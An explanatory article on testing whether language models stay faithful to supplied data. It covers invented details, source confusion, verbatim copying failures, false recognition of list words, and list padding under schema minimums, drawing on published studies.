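# Testing whether language models invent details or confuse supplied data with background knowledge

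## What can go wrong when a model restates the data it was given?

A language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what is likely to come next. Users often ask a model to restate a document, table or list they supply, by repeating it, listing its contents or filling in a form from it. Errors in this work are usually called "hallucinations", but the term is broad. *A Survey on Hallucination in Large Language Models* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2024) applies it both to a summary that puts the source of the Nile in a mountain range when the supplied text puts it in the Great Lakes region, and to an answer that blames the Eiffel Tower for the extinction of the "Parisian tiger", an animal that never existed. Restating tests cover errors like the one in the Nile summary, which anyone with the supplied text can check in a few seconds, while checking the tiger claim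 takes some research.

### Context and background knowledge

The context is everything that the prompt supplies to the model, including documents, tables and instructions. Anthropic, in *Context windows*, a documentation page for its Claude models, likens it to a "working memory" and distinguishes it from the text the model trained on. (Anthropic also counts the answer the model is writing. For a restating test only the supplied part matters, because the tester checks the answer against that.)

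Background knowledge is what the model learned in training and can produce without the context. Papers call it parametric knowledge or memory because it is stored in the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Anthropic explains in *How context affects Claude's performance and cost* that the model gained the ability to recite facts as a side effect of learning to predict the next word across an enormous body of text. A model that reliably continues "The capital of France is" with "Paris" has, for practical purposes, stored that fact.

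A model uses the supplied document and its training in a single calculation. To pick the next token (a word or a fragment of one), it passes all the text so far through its parameters and obtains a probability for every token it could write. The document is part of that text, and training set the parameters, so both influence the result. The chosen token has no label showing which source it came from. *Context or Knowledge* (Afendulev, Dontsov and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a question about the French capital. The model answers "Paris" both when the document states that the capital is Paris and when the document is a sentence about snow melting on the hills.

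Longer answers can switch between the supplied data and the model's background knowledge from one sentence to the next, and ordinary output doesn't separate the two. Researchers can train a model to separate them. *DisentQA* (2022) describes a question-answering model that gives two answers to each question, one from the supplied passage and one from memory.

### Faithful and factual

An answer is faithful if the supplied context supports it and factual if it is true of the world, so it can be one without the other. *Can LLMs Detect Intrinsic Hallucinations in Paraphrasing and Machine Translation?* (2025) makes the same distinction and treats the two properties as independent.

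One short document is enough to show the independence. Bang, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *HalluLens*, use a passage stating that the most recent Summer Olympics was in 2024 and took place in Cape Town. The year is right and the city is wrong, since the Games were in Paris. With one more wrong city, the example fills all four cells:

| | True of the world (factual) | False of the world (not factual) |
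|---|---|---|
| **The document supports it (faithful)** | "The Games took place in 2024." | "The Games took place in Cape Town." |
| **The document does not support it (unfaithful)** | "The Games took place in Paris." | "The Games took place in Rome." |

The error in the "Paris" cell is easy to miss because a reader who checks the answer against an encyclopedia will mark it correct. But the document says something else, so the answer is wrong for a proofreader who asked what the document contains, perhaps to catch the document's mistake.

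Human writers also add true details that their source text doesn't support. Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020), in *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, gave annotators five one-sentence summaries of each of 500 BBC articles, four from machines and one from the journalist. They counted a summary as unfaithful when all three annotators marked at least one word in it as unsupported. Between 73% and 79% of the machine summaries were unfaithful, depending on the system, and so were 77% of the journalists'. The journalists had presumably made few mistakes. They knew things about the story that the rest of the article left out, and they put them in the opening line, which served as the summary. But when annotators checked the unfaithful summaries against Wikipedia and Google, over 90% of the hallucinations from even the best system were wrong. Those systems are long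 obsolete, but the journalists' result still matters because it shows that a strict test of faithfulness will fail good writing unless the task was only to restate the source.

### Four faults in one inventory

Suppose a small, imaginary museum keeps this record:

1. Wall telephone, oak case, 1907
2. Mercury barometer, 1870; condition good in 2015, fair in 2023
3. Brass microscope, 12 inches tall
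4. Treadle sewing machine, 1912
5. Pocket globe, paper over plaster

A curator asks a model to restate it in prose, adding nothing and leaving nothing out. The model returns:

> The inventory has a 1907 wall telephone in an oak case, listed as the invention of Alexander Graham Bell; an 1870 mercury barometer, whose condition has worsened steadily since 2015; a brass microscope about 30 centimetres tall; and a 1912 treadle sewing machine, donated by a local tailor's widow.

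The tailor's widow is an **invented detail**, meaning a specific claim that the context does not support and that is not known to come from background knowledge. The museum is imaginary, so no training text can have described its donors.

The barometer's steady decline is an **over-extension**, a claim that starts from the context but goes further than the context supports. Two inspections show that the barometer was in worse condition in 2023 than in 2015. They don't show whether it declined year by year or was damaged in a single fall, or what happened to it after 2023.

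Bell's name is a case of **source confusion**, which means presenting background knowledge as if it came from the context, or changing the context to fit background knowledge. Bell is the standard answer to who invented the telephone, but the inventory contains no inventors, so the word "listed" is false. *The Map of Misbelief* (2025) gives an example of the second kind, in which the context says Google was founded in 2001 and the model answers 1998. The model's date is correct, but it misstates the context. Models sometimes follow the context and sometimes follow background knowledge when the two conflict, and researchers test this separately.

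The answer leaves out the pocket globe. This is an **omission**, an item that the user asked for and the context includes, but the answer lacks. Omissions are easy to miss if you read only the output, because every sentence in the output may be correct.

### The microscope

Few curators would object to "about 30 centimetres", even though the record doesn't use centimetres. Maynez and colleagues don't count paraphrases, or anything else a reader can infer from the document, as hallucinations. *Improving Faithfulness in Abstractive Summarization with Contrast Candidate Generation and Selection* (2021) mentions a summary that correctly refers to three fugitives, a number the story never states but a reader can get by counting them.

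The harder cases need a fact from outside. Ding, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *The Gray Zone of Faithfulness*, discuss a news story in which the golfer Jack Nicklaus collects his sixth green jacket. A model's summary has him winning the Masters Tournament six times. To a golf fan this is a paraphrase, because the jacket is the winner's prize. Another reader will look for the Masters in the passage and not find it. Ding and colleagues deal with this by giving such sentences a class of their own. Write D for the document, E for knowledge of the outside world, s for the sentence under test, and ⊨ for "logically implies". Their main classes are then:

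- **Explicitly supported:** D ⊨ s, and every event, relation or state in s has an equivalent in D.
- **Implicitly supported:** D ⊨ s, but without that one-to-one match.
- **Contradicting:** D ⊨ not-s.
- **Out-dependent:** D alone does not imply s, but D and E together do. The green jacket belongs here.
- **Fabricated:** D implies neither s nor not-s, and adding E does not establish s.

Another class covers ambiguous sentences, which may be judged faithful or unfaithful depending on how one reads them. The researchers sorted 2,044 summary sentences into these classes. Across all models, 74% of sentences were supported by the document, about 15% contradicted it or were fabricated, and 9% depended on outside knowledge. For GPT-5, an OpenAI model from 2025, 6% of sentences were unfaithful and 16% were out-dependent or ambiguous. Counting those 16% as errors would more than triple GPT-5's error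 rate. I would therefore distrust any comparison of faithfulness scores without a stated rule for scoring such sentences.

The microscope example is hard to classify. Ding and colleagues treat knowledge of word meanings as part of reading the document and exclude it from E, but the length of an inch could count as either word meaning or world knowledge. A tester can decide how to treat unit conversions before scoring starts, or tell the model to keep the original units.

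### "Intrinsic" and "extrinsic"

Much of the literature sorts these errors under two older labels, intrinsic and extrinsic hallucination. *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (2022) gives the usual definitions, in which an intrinsic hallucination contradicts the source and an extrinsic one cannot be verified from it. In the survey's example, an article reports that the US Food and Drug Administration approved an Ebola vaccine in 2019. A claim in the summary that the agency rejected the vaccine would be intrinsic. A sentence about Chinese trials of a COVID-19 vaccine would be extrinsic because the article never mentions them, though it may well be true.

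Both labels thus describe unfaithful output, and neither settles whether the output is factual. They fit the museum's faults only loosely:

- The tailor's widow is extrinsic.
- Source confusion can be either. Adding Bell is extrinsic, while replacing 2001 with 1998 is intrinsic.
- The barometer depends on whose definition one uses. Maynez and colleagues call an error intrinsic when it misrepresents material from the document, which suits the steady decline. Under the survey's wording the decline is extrinsic, since two inspections do not contradict it.
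- The missing globe has no label at all, because both terms apply only to what the model wrote.

The labels have also changed. Huang and colleagues replaced them with "factuality hallucination" and "faithfulness hallucination". Bang and colleagues kept the old words but redefined them. In their scheme, intrinsic means inconsistent with the input, including content the input merely fails to support, and extrinsic means inconsistent with the training data. The tailor's widow example, extrinsic in 2022, meets their definition of intrinsic. Their description of extrinsic errors also mentions content that the input can neither support nor refute, so such content fits both classes. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) adopts the newer scheme. Readers therefore need to check which definition a reported rate of "extrinsic hallucination" uses.

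### Why restating makes a good test

Whether an answer is an error depends on which source has authority. In *A Unified Definition of Hallucination*, Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2025) imagine a model that receives a passage placing Sherlock Holmes at 221B Baker Street. When asked where Holmes lives, the model answers that he is a fictional character with no real address. A researcher who studies summaries might call that a hallucination because it contradicts the passage, while one who studies general question answering might call it correct. Liu and colleagues conclude that every test should specify what counts as true, how much of that the model can see, and which source prevails in a conflict.

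A restating task makes these questions easy to settle because the document defines what is true and the model can see all of it. If the document conflicts with background knowledge, the document prevails. We also treat the document as complete, so the claim that the tailor's widow donated the sewing machine, which the inventory doesn't mention, is an error. Without that rule, the claim would only be unverified, because a museum may know more about the machine than it writes in the inventory.

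A tester can therefore check the model's restatement against the prompt. Bang and colleagues describe errors against a given input as generally easy to verify, whereas for an answer from memory the relevant truth "could be anywhere in the training data". Checking against the input takes much less work. Maynez and colleagues' annotators needed search engines to judge whether a summary was true, but a person can judge whether the restatement of the museum data is faithful by reading five lines of text. The tester can also make up the document, as in the museum example, and so know everything about it.

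When a model is asked to repeat a text exactly, any difference is an error, and a simple program can find it. When the model lists items from a text, the tester can check for both additions and omissions. When it fills in a form, the tester can include a field for which the document has no entry, such as "Donor", to see whether the model leaves it blank.

The prompt has to state whether the model may add background knowledge. Maynez and colleagues argue that a summary may draw on such knowledge if the result is factual. A museum visitor, for example, might be glad to hear about Bell. Anthropic's *Reduce hallucinations* advises developers to tell the model explicitly to use only the documents provided and not its general knowledge. Mentioning Bell is an error if the prompt includes that instruction, but otherwise the tester may be penalising a helpful answer to a vague request.

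### Where an added detail came from

A restating test can show that Bell and the tailor's widow are absent from the inventory, but it can't show on its own where the model got them. The claim about Bell looks like background knowledge because it is familiar and true, but that inference relies on information from outside the test. The widow looks like an invention because the museum is imaginary. If the museum were real, the same words might be garbled background knowledge from its website.

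Some studies settle by definition whether a detail was invented or recalled. *When Context Leads but Parametric Memory Follows in Large Language Models* (2024) classes any sentence that the context does not entail as parametric knowledge. This works for measuring how far answers depart from the context, but it would count an invented detail, such as the tailor's widow, as something the model knows.

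Correct details can also come from memory. If the document was in the model's training data, the model may reproduce a line it memorized, and the result will look like careful reading. Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Attribution Blind Spot* that the output alone is not enough to tell the two apart. Asking the model for its source may not help either, since Afendulev and colleagues, who studied what such self-reports depend on, do not claim that they are reliable in general. To find the source of a detail, a tester has to change something, for example by removing the document and asking again.

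## Can models repeat a text or list exactly?

The simplest restating task is to repeat a text word for word. Leading models of mid-2026 could copy 3,000 random letters almost perfectly, but they often failed when long stretches of the text were alike. Models also make errors when repeating long lists of numbers, although limits on answer length may explain some of these errors. Researchers had earlier tested whether a model repeats a mistake in a text or corrects it, and whether it treats a word that fits a list as if it were on the list.

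### How a transformer copies

Nearly all current language models are transformers, a type of neural network built around an operation called attention. When a transformer computes the next token, attention draws information from the earlier tokens, weighting some more than others. A transformer has many units, called attention heads, that do this.

*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) describes how two attention heads in different layers can work together to copy text. The head in the earlier layer adds to each token some information about the token before it. The head in the later layer, called an induction head, uses that information to attend to the token that followed an earlier occurrence of the current token, and raises that token's score. For example, if a model is repeating the museum inventory and has just written "Brass", an induction head attends to "microscope", which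 followed "Brass" in the prompt, and raises its score.

A model sometimes has to match more than one word to find its place in the text. In the barometer's entry, "condition good in 2015, fair in 2023", the word "in" comes before two different years, so the model has to match "fair in" to get 2023.

Wen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Language Models Struggle to Copy*, contrast this matching of context with copying by position, in which the model works out which token it is writing, say the 40th, and fetches the 40th token of the source. Copying by position would work for any text, but the distance between a token and its copy depends on the text's length, so the model has to work out that distance each time. They trained a small transformer to copy strings and found signs of both methods in its attention patterns.

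Some attention heads copy meaning instead of exact tokens. *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (Feucht, Todd and colleagues, 2025) found heads that copy whole words as units and also help with translation. When the researchers disabled the heads that copy single tokens, models paraphrased text they would otherwise have copied verbatim.

An induction head only raises a score, and the rest of the network scores every token too. Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *When Copying Is Hard*, measure how safely the correct token wins. If o[v] is the model's score for token v, and x is the next token of the source, the margin is

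Δ = o[x] − max o[v], taken over every v other than x.

A model that always writes its highest-scoring token copies correctly when the margin Δ is positive and makes an error when it is negative. In Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, most correctly copied tokens had a large positive margin, while the margins for errors clustered near zero. In one example, the model was copying a random key containing "IPv" and wrote "Ipv" instead, where the margin dipped just below zero.

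### Familiar phrases

A familiar phrase can shrink or reverse the correct word's lead over other words. After "Absence makes the heart grow", training gives "fonder" a high score. If the text to be copied ends in "heavy" instead, the copying heads have to raise the score of "heavy" above that of "fonder".

*Inverse Scaling* (McKenzie, Lyzhov et al., 2023) reports two tests of this conflict. Both came from the Inverse Scaling Prize, a public contest to find tasks on which larger models do worse than smaller ones.

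- **Resisting Correction** has 7,344 examples. The prompt contains an instruction to repeat the input and some sentences with correct repetitions. Then comes a sentence with something odd in it, such as "We suspect that larger language models will follow prios over directions." The prompt also supplies the start of the answer, up to "follow". The correct next word is the misspelled "prios", and the wrong one is "priors".
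- **Memo Trap** has 936 examples. In one, the instruction is to write a quote that ends in the word "heavy", and the prompt supplies the opening "Absence makes the heart grow". The choice is between "heavy" and "fonder".

In both tasks, the scorer computes the probability of two given continuations and takes the more probable one as the model's answer, instead of letting the model write freely. Guessing would therefore give 50%. Crowd workers agreed with the official answer on every example they checked.

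In most model families, larger models did worse. On Memo Trap, GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model in 2023, scored below chance and below every GPT-3 model. Training models to follow instructions did not fix the problem, and on Resisting Correction, scores fell more steeply with size in two series of models trained this way. McKenzie and colleagues suggest that larger models do worse because they rely more on what they learned in training and less on the prompt. Memorizing can also damage the mechanism models use to copy. In *Scaling Laws and Interpretability of Learning from Repeated Data* (2022), models that overfitted to repeated training text became worse at copying, and their induction heads deteriorated.

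In *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped*, Wei, Tay and Le (2022) ran the same tasks on Google's PaLM models and found that the decline did not continue at every size. The largest PaLM model was trained with about five times as much compute as any model in the original contest.

| PaLM model | Resisting Correction, correct | Memo Trap, correct |
|---|---|---|
| 1 billion parameters | 95.2% | 55.9% |
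| 8 billion | 90.9% | 38.3% |
| 62 billion | 96.6% | 44.1% |
| 540 billion | 98.4% | 57.8% |

Scores fell and then rose again as models grew, a pattern Wei and colleagues call U-shaped. They speculate that medium-sized models have learned the famous phrase but cannot yet ignore it, while the largest ones can. On Resisting Correction, even the worst PaLM model was right nine times in ten, but on Memo Trap the best one barely beat guessing. GPT-4 later scored below chance on Memo Trap, so size alone did not determine performance.

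The prompt also affected accuracy. In a related task, models had to repeat a famous quotation with a change in it. The 62-billion-parameter PaLM got 81% right when it answered directly and 92% when it first wrote out some reasoning.

Reruns on models from 2025 and 2026 are hard to find. Most of the models in the contest were not trained to follow instructions, so their scores are a poor guide to how a current chat model would treat a misspelled sentence. These tasks also don't show how a model uses an altered fact to answer a question, since the model only has to reproduce a word.

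### Repetitive text

Random text has no familiar version that a model could reproduce instead. In *Copying Under Repetition*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Qwen3.5 to copy strings of 30, 100, 300, 1,000 and 3,000 lowercase letters. Some strings were random, some were made up of single-letter blocks averaging about 100 letters each, and some repeated one letter throughout. They ran 50 trials for each length and type, and counted a copy as correct only if it matched exactly.

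The models copied random strings almost perfectly. On long repetitive strings, they sometimes wrote far too many letters or stopped early. Qwen3.5 returned nothing in none of its 250 trials with random strings, 43 of 250 with blocks, and 69 of 250 with a single repeated letter.

Matching context fails in a run of identical letters because every position looks like the next. The model can easily predict which letter to write but not when to stop. Guo and colleagues prove that certain transformers must fail on such text because computers store numbers with limited precision. Adding the same small amount repeatedly eventually stops changing the total, so once a run is long enough, one more identical letter does not change the prediction. A model that correctly writes the last letter of the copy will then keep writing that letter past the end.

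The proof covers transformers with little or no built-in information about position, but not those with rotary encoding (RoPE), which most leading models use to represent word order. However, small rotary models that Guo and colleagues trained for the task also had trouble copying strings of one repeated letter. At nearly 2,000 letters, about the longest length in their training, the models copied only 26% of these strings correctly, compared with 97% of random strings.

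Transformers can copy repetitive text, although the usual designs do not learn to do it reliably. Guo and colleagues built a two-layer model that represents position differently. Four of its heads track a token's distance from the start of the string as remainders after division by 5, 7, 11 and 13. No two distances below 5 × 7 × 11 × 13 = 5,005 give the same four remainders, so the model can distinguish all those positions. It copied every test string within its training range and stayed near-perfect up to about 5,005 letters.

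Realistic data can be repetitive too. Wen and colleagues generated readings from simulated physics experiments, such as oscillations, and asked models to turn them into a list in the programming language Python. They tested 50 lists at each of four lengths: 200, 300, 400 and 500 values. GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4 Pro all made errors in a substantial share of the lists, and accuracy fell as the lists grew.

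Wen and colleagues deliberately chose repetitive material, so their results overstate the risk for ordinary text. To isolate the effect of repetition, they repeated a block of 4 to 10 symbols until the string was 1,000 symbols long, then changed some symbols at random. Models copied the strings more accurately when these changes broke up more of the repeated blocks. A log of regular sensor readings is therefore a harder copying test than a list of unrelated serial numbers of the same length.

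### Long lists, clauses and keys

Models have little trouble repeating short sequences of numbers. De Langis, Park and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for Robust Cognitive Evaluation of LLMs*, asked six open models to repeat up to 50 random digits. All six were nearly perfect, while people manage about seven digits. Models also rarely miscopy numbers while solving arithmetic problems. *Mathematical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) examined 100 answers from each of nine models on problems with the largest numbers. Qwen 2.5 7B made four copying errors, three other small models made one each, and the remaining five, including GPT-4o, made none.

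Long lists gave much worse results. *Verbatim Data Transcription Failures in LLM Code Generation* (Haque, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 open models by giving them lists of long decimal numbers and asking for Python code that contained every number. Each model had 200 runs at each list length.

| Numbers in the list | Average share copied, all models | Runs with every number present | Average share copied, best model |
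|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63.5% | 41% | 100% |
| 300 | 15.7% | 0% | 73.9% |
| 500 | 7.1% | 0% | 35.9% |

Perfect runs should become less common as lists get longer. If a model copies each number correctly with probability q, and its errors are independent, it copies all N numbers with probability q^N. With q = 0.999, 90% of runs would be perfect for 100 numbers and 61% for 500, but the average share of numbers copied would stay at 99.9% for any length. The best model in the table, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, went from copying every number to copying about a third of them as the lists grew, so independent errors at a constant rate cannot explain its results.

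The best run on a 500-number list contained 271 of the numbers. Haque and colleagues say this could reflect a limit on output length or a tendency to stop early, but they did not have the output lengths to check. A Llama model with 3 billion parameters copied a whole 100-number list in 94.5% of runs, while models with 123 billion and 236 billion parameters never did, so the larger models probably failed for some reason other than copying ability.

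Cut-offs don't explain all the missing numbers, since the output in 56.5% of the 500-number runs contained none of them. The scoring program only checked whether each number appeared somewhere in the output, so it wouldn't have caught numbers that a model added, repeated or put in the wrong order.

Zhang and colleagues tested passages that people might really need verbatim. Averaged over three small open models, the share of exact answers was:

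- **Computer code:** 77%
- **Passages from scientific articles:** 62%
- **Random keys like those used for secure logins:** 55%
- **Contract clauses:** 14%

DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a much larger model, reached 56% on the contracts. But the model also had to find the right clause and put it into a structured format. Further training on the task brought all three small models to at least 90%, which suggests that many of their errors came from choosing or formatting the clause.

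The random keys are a cleaner test of copying. Zhang and colleagues built an add-on that adjusts the margin when it is close to zero. It raised one model's score on the keys from 43% to 100% without changing the model itself, so many of that model's errors had been near misses. Haque and colleagues recommend using ordinary software to copy the data when every digit matters.

### Words that were never on the list

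Psychologists use the Deese–Roediger–McDermott (DRM) test to study false additions to a list. People study words such as "bed", "rest", "tired" and "dream". All of them relate to "sleep", which is not on the list, yet many people later say they saw it. Psychologists call the missing word the critical lure.

de Langis and colleagues adapted the test for chat models. The first message contained 12 word lists, and 168 further messages each asked whether a particular word had been on them. The researchers repeated this with 30 variations of the prompt. For comparison, they cite a study in which people accepted 70% of the lures.

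*Analyzing Memory Effects in Large Language Models* (Cao, Schooler and Zafarani, 2025) tested OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on eight lists with 120 words in total. The table shows how often each model wrongly identified a word as having been on the lists.

| Model | Study | Critical lures accepted | Other absent words accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | de Langis and colleagues | 20.2% | 0% |
| Gemma 2 27B | de Langis and colleagues | 0% | 0% |
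| Llama 3.1 8B | de Langis and colleagues | 6.8% | 0% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | de Langis and colleagues | 1.1% | 0% |
| Qwen2 7B | de Langis and colleagues | 31.7% | 32.8% |
| Qwen2 72B | de Langis and colleagues | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-4.1 | Cao and colleagues | 11.4% | 5.3% |

The last column is essential for interpreting the lure results. Qwen2 7B accepted nearly a third of the lures, but it accepted other absent words just as often, so it was unreliable in general and had no special weakness for related words. Gemma 2 9B did have that weakness, because all its false answers concerned lures.

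Cao and colleagues describe GPT-4.1's result as highly consistent with the human effect. The direction is the same, but GPT-4.1's rate of 11.4% is far below the human rate. Two small open models they also tested, Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B, rejected every lure.

The studies may disagree because they used different models, lists and prompts. Cao and colleagues also ran each open model once per condition, whereas de Langis and colleagues averaged over 30 prompts. The amount of text in the context may also matter. In a separate experiment with made-up pairs of objects and locations, Cao and colleagues asked GPT-4.1 nearly 2,000 questions in one conversation. It wrongly accepted 13% of false pairs near the start and 65% near the end, but still recognized almost all the true pairs. De Langis and colleagues saw no such decline over their 168 questions.

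In *The Geometry of Forgetting*, Barman, Starenky and colleagues (2026) report a more human-like figure for a different kind of system, embedding models, which turn a text into a list of numbers so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. They counted a word as "remembered" if its similarity to the studied words passed a threshold. They set the threshold just high enough to exclude all unrelated words, and 58% of the lures still passed, close to the 55% they cite for people.

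That result is weak evidence about chat models. An embedding model in this set-up judges words only by similarity of meaning, and "sleep" is very similar to "bed" and "dream". A chat model has the list in its context and can look for the word itself. The 58% also depends on the threshold, since a stricter one would accept fewer lures.

All these tests measure recognition, in which the tester names a word and the model says whether it was on the list. In free recall, the model writes out the list without hints. Recognition tests can't show which words a model would add or leave out in free recall, and good recognition does not guarantee good recall.

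*Memory GAPS* (Chauvet, 2024) tested Mistral-7B's recognition and cued recall, in which the tester gives a hint, on a list of 48 common words. With the list and the question in the same prompt, the model made no recognition errors. But when Chauvet asked for a list word associated with a given cue, the model produced a word from the list only 49% of the time, even when the cue was strongly associated with one, compared with 54% for people.

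The model did much worse when the questions came later in a conversation. It then said "yes" to 46% of words that had been on the list and to between 41% and 50% of words that had not. Guessing would produce about the same result, so the model may not have been using the list at all. When asked for the first word, the second word and so on, it gave words that were not on the list, and in one run they were all edible fruits. These results come from one small model from early 2024.

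Free-recall versions of the DRM test for chat models are hard to find, but they would be easy to run. With the list still in the prompt, free recall is a copying task. A tester could ask for the whole list and separately count the missing words, the lures and any other additions. Comparing lures with other additions would show whether the model tends to add related words in particular or just makes copying errors in general.

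## What do models add when asked to list what a document contains?

Listing what a document contains takes more judgement than copying from it, because the model has to decide which parts belong on the list and when the list is complete. Asking for a specific number of items can lead to mistakes in both decisions. If the document has fewer items than the prompt asks for, many models fill the remaining places, mostly with real but irrelevant text from the document. If the document has hundreds of items, models that answer in a single reply tend to leave most of them out.

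### An email with one request

Software that collects data from documents usually needs the model's answer in a fixed format. A developer describes the format in a schema, a machine-readable template that names each field and list, and pastes it into the prompt. In JSON Schema, a widely used standard, `"minItems": 3` means that a list must have at least three entries. The developer writes the schema once, before knowing what any particular document will contain.

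Barali and Paudel (2026), in *Padding to k*, tested what happens when the document falls short of that minimum. In one example, the document is an email in which a man called Alan asks a colleague what percentage of their time they expect to spend on certain matters. The prompt is "List all the requests", with a schema that sets a minimum of three. Qwen3.5-9B, an open model with 9 billion parameters, returned these entries:

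1. The question about the percentage of time
2. A sentence saying that the accounting group realizes the answer will be a guess
3. "Thanks, Alan"

All three entries are real text from the email, so the model invented nothing. Its answer is still unfaithful because it wrongly calls the last two entries requests.

The test used 558 real documents, including emails, meeting transcripts, receipts, job advertisements, medical case reports and passages from novels. They came from published datasets in which people had already marked the items to be listed, such as the purchases on a receipt. Barali and Paudel cleaned up these lists of marked items under written rules. An AI assistant made the first pass, and one of the researchers checked every decision. Each researcher also counted the items in 40 documents without seeing the lists. One researcher's counts matched the lists for 35 documents and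 the other's for 38.

Here n is the number of true items in a document and k is the number requested in the prompt. In the email, n = 1 and k = 3, so there are k − n = 2 places that no true item can fill. The documents had 0 to 6 true items, and the prompts used k = 1, 3 and 5. The main results come from eight open-weight models (ones whose parameters anyone can download) with 0.8 to 32 billion parameters.

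Barali and Paudel tested eight conditions that varied in how they specified the number of entries to list. Some prompts gave no number, and some gave it in ordinary prose. Others put a minimum or maximum in the schema without enforcing it. In the last two conditions, software enforced the minimum by blocking any token that would break the schema, so the model could hardly end its list before reaching that minimum.

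### How much a minimum adds

The table gives the results for k = 3 and k = 5, averaged over the eight models. The middle column covers documents with fewer than k items, and repeated entries and placeholders such as "N/A" don't count towards a list's length. The last column covers all documents with at least one item, and its values depend on a program that matches the entries to the true items.

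| How the prompt gives the count | Lists longer than the true count | True items left out |
|---|---|---|
| No count | 34.5% | 17.0% |
| "Up to k", in prose | 42.7% | 20.0% |
| "Exactly k", in prose | 50.9% | 21.6% |
| Maximum shown in the schema | 35.7% | 20.9% |
| Minimum shown in the schema | 55.4% | 18.2% |
| Minimum shown, plus a line saying fewer is fine | 31.0% | 24.3% |
| Minimum enforced | 90.1% | 8.6% |
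| Minimum enforced, "N/A" allowed | 51.0% | 13.6% |

Showing models a minimum number of items increased the share of lists that exceeded the true count by about 20 percentage points. Enforcing the minimum had a much larger effect, but this is weak evidence of the models' own tendencies because the software forces them to either pad the list or use placeholders.

The 34.5% in the first row is ordinary error, since models often list things that don't belong even when the prompt gives no number. To separate this error from the effect of the minimum, Barali and Paudel looked only at cases where a model's list had exactly the right number of entries when the prompt gave no count. Showing a minimum made 35.2% of those lists too long, compared with only 5.0% for a maximum. They added this analysis after seeing the data, but it is the clearest measure of the minimum's effect.

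The effect varied widely between models. Gemma 4 31B had the lowest rate of overlong lists when no count was given, 14.4%, and one of the highest when a minimum was shown, 62.5%. Olmo 3.1 32B's rate rose from 42.2% to 57.8%. Lists from the two smallest models did not get clearly longer. One of these models, Qwen3.5-0.8B, often wrote its answer inside a copy of the schema, and the scoring program treated such answers as empty lists.

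Barali and Paudel also ran six other open-weight models through commercial hosting services, and all six wrote longer lists when given a minimum length. DeepSeek V3.2 added the most, an average of 2.39 entries per list, compared with 0.62 for the eight main models together. Some of the hosted models are far larger than the main eight, so size does not seem to prevent padding.

Raising the requested minimum from 3 to 5 entries for the same document added 0.61 entries on average, about 0.3 for each extra entry requested. When a minimum was requested, 37.1% of the lists fell short of it.

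The result doesn't depend much on how Barali and Paudel cleaned the answer lists. Their counts differ from the original annotators' in about a quarter of the documents, but using the original counts lowers the increase only from 20.9 to 19.3 percentage points.

Real schemas rarely set minimums of three or five. Barali and Paudel checked 9,542 and found that 0.3% required two or more entries in a list of text items or records, while 7.7% required at least one. The common risk is therefore a schema that requires at least one entry when the document has nothing to list. For documents with nothing to list, 34.9% of outputs had at least one entry when the prompt gave no count. Showing the model a minimum of one raised this to 42.3%, and enforcing that minimum raised it to 82.4%.

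### What fills the extra places

When the model was shown a minimum number of entries, 62.9% of the extra entries were real text of the wrong kind. Another 7.5% were fragments of true items that the model had split in two, and most of the rest were invented. When the software enforced the minimum, the share of real text of the wrong kind rose to 79.6%.

Models also padded their lists for other documents in the test, as with Alan's sign-off. When asked to list the items bought on a receipt whose only purchase was cream cheese, Qwen3.5-9B also listed "SUB TOTAL" and "GRAND TOTAL". Ministral 3 14B found all three drugs in a medical case report but invented two more, including "coronary angiography contrast agent (if applicable)". The hedge in brackets would help a human reader, but a program that reads the list would record another drug.

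A common safeguard is to check that each entry occurs in the source. This removes nearly all the inventions, but when models were shown a minimum number of entries, 46.6% of the extra entries still passed an exact-match check. The check also rejects some correct answers, as only 80.6% of the entries for true items passed. Some of the rejected entries were legitimate summaries of what someone had said in a meeting, which an exact match can't find.

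Models pick up irrelevant text even when they aren't asked for a minimum number of items. Qian (2026), in *From Unreliable to Usable*, asked models to extract the names of hacker groups, software vulnerabilities and attack techniques from 315 reports on cyberattacks. The models found most of the right names but also listed many others. GLM-5.3-Flash listed an average of 15.1 vulnerabilities per report, although the answer key never had more than two.

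Qian estimates that 65.6% of the wrong entries were background mentions, names that appear in the report but don't belong to the attack it describes. Only 1.2% had no support in the text. Another 19.9% were relevant to the attack but missing from the answer key, which covers only the main names, so the models were somewhat better than their scores suggest. Two language models labelled the entries, and a third settled disagreements. All the documents come from one field, so the proportions may not carry over to receipts or emails, but both studies found far more misplaced text than invented text.

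In *From Loops to Oops*, Ivgi, Yoran and colleagues (2024) tested how models list facts from memory, without a document. They gave older models prompts such as "The following 25 colors are in the Olympic rings", although the rings have only five. The lists typically began with correct answers, moved on to invented ones and ended in repetition. Larger models invented more answers and repeated themselves less.

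The number 25 was only part of the cause. When Ivgi and colleagues removed it, the larger models in one series still produced 6.2 invented answers on average, compared with 2.9 for the smaller ones. Many of these models had not been trained to follow instructions, so they may not have stopped when they should have. However, nearly all the instruction-trained models invented more when told to list only facts they were sure of.

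### Fixes that lose true items

Padding was least common in Barali and Paudel's test when the prompt included the line "If the document contains fewer than k, list all available ones." With that line, 31.0% of lists were too long, slightly fewer than when the prompt gave no count. But the models left out 24.3% of the true items, up from 17.0%, so the line seems to have worked partly by making them list less.

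The average hides large differences between models:

| Model | Too long: no count → "fewer is fine" | Left out: no count → "fewer is fine" |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 14.4% → 16.0% | 8.6% → 7.9% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 23.1% → 42.2% | 5.2% → 7.1% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 26.3% → 18.0% | 13.5% → 26.9% |
| Olmo 3.1 32B | 42.2% → 18.7% | 11.5% → 34.6% |

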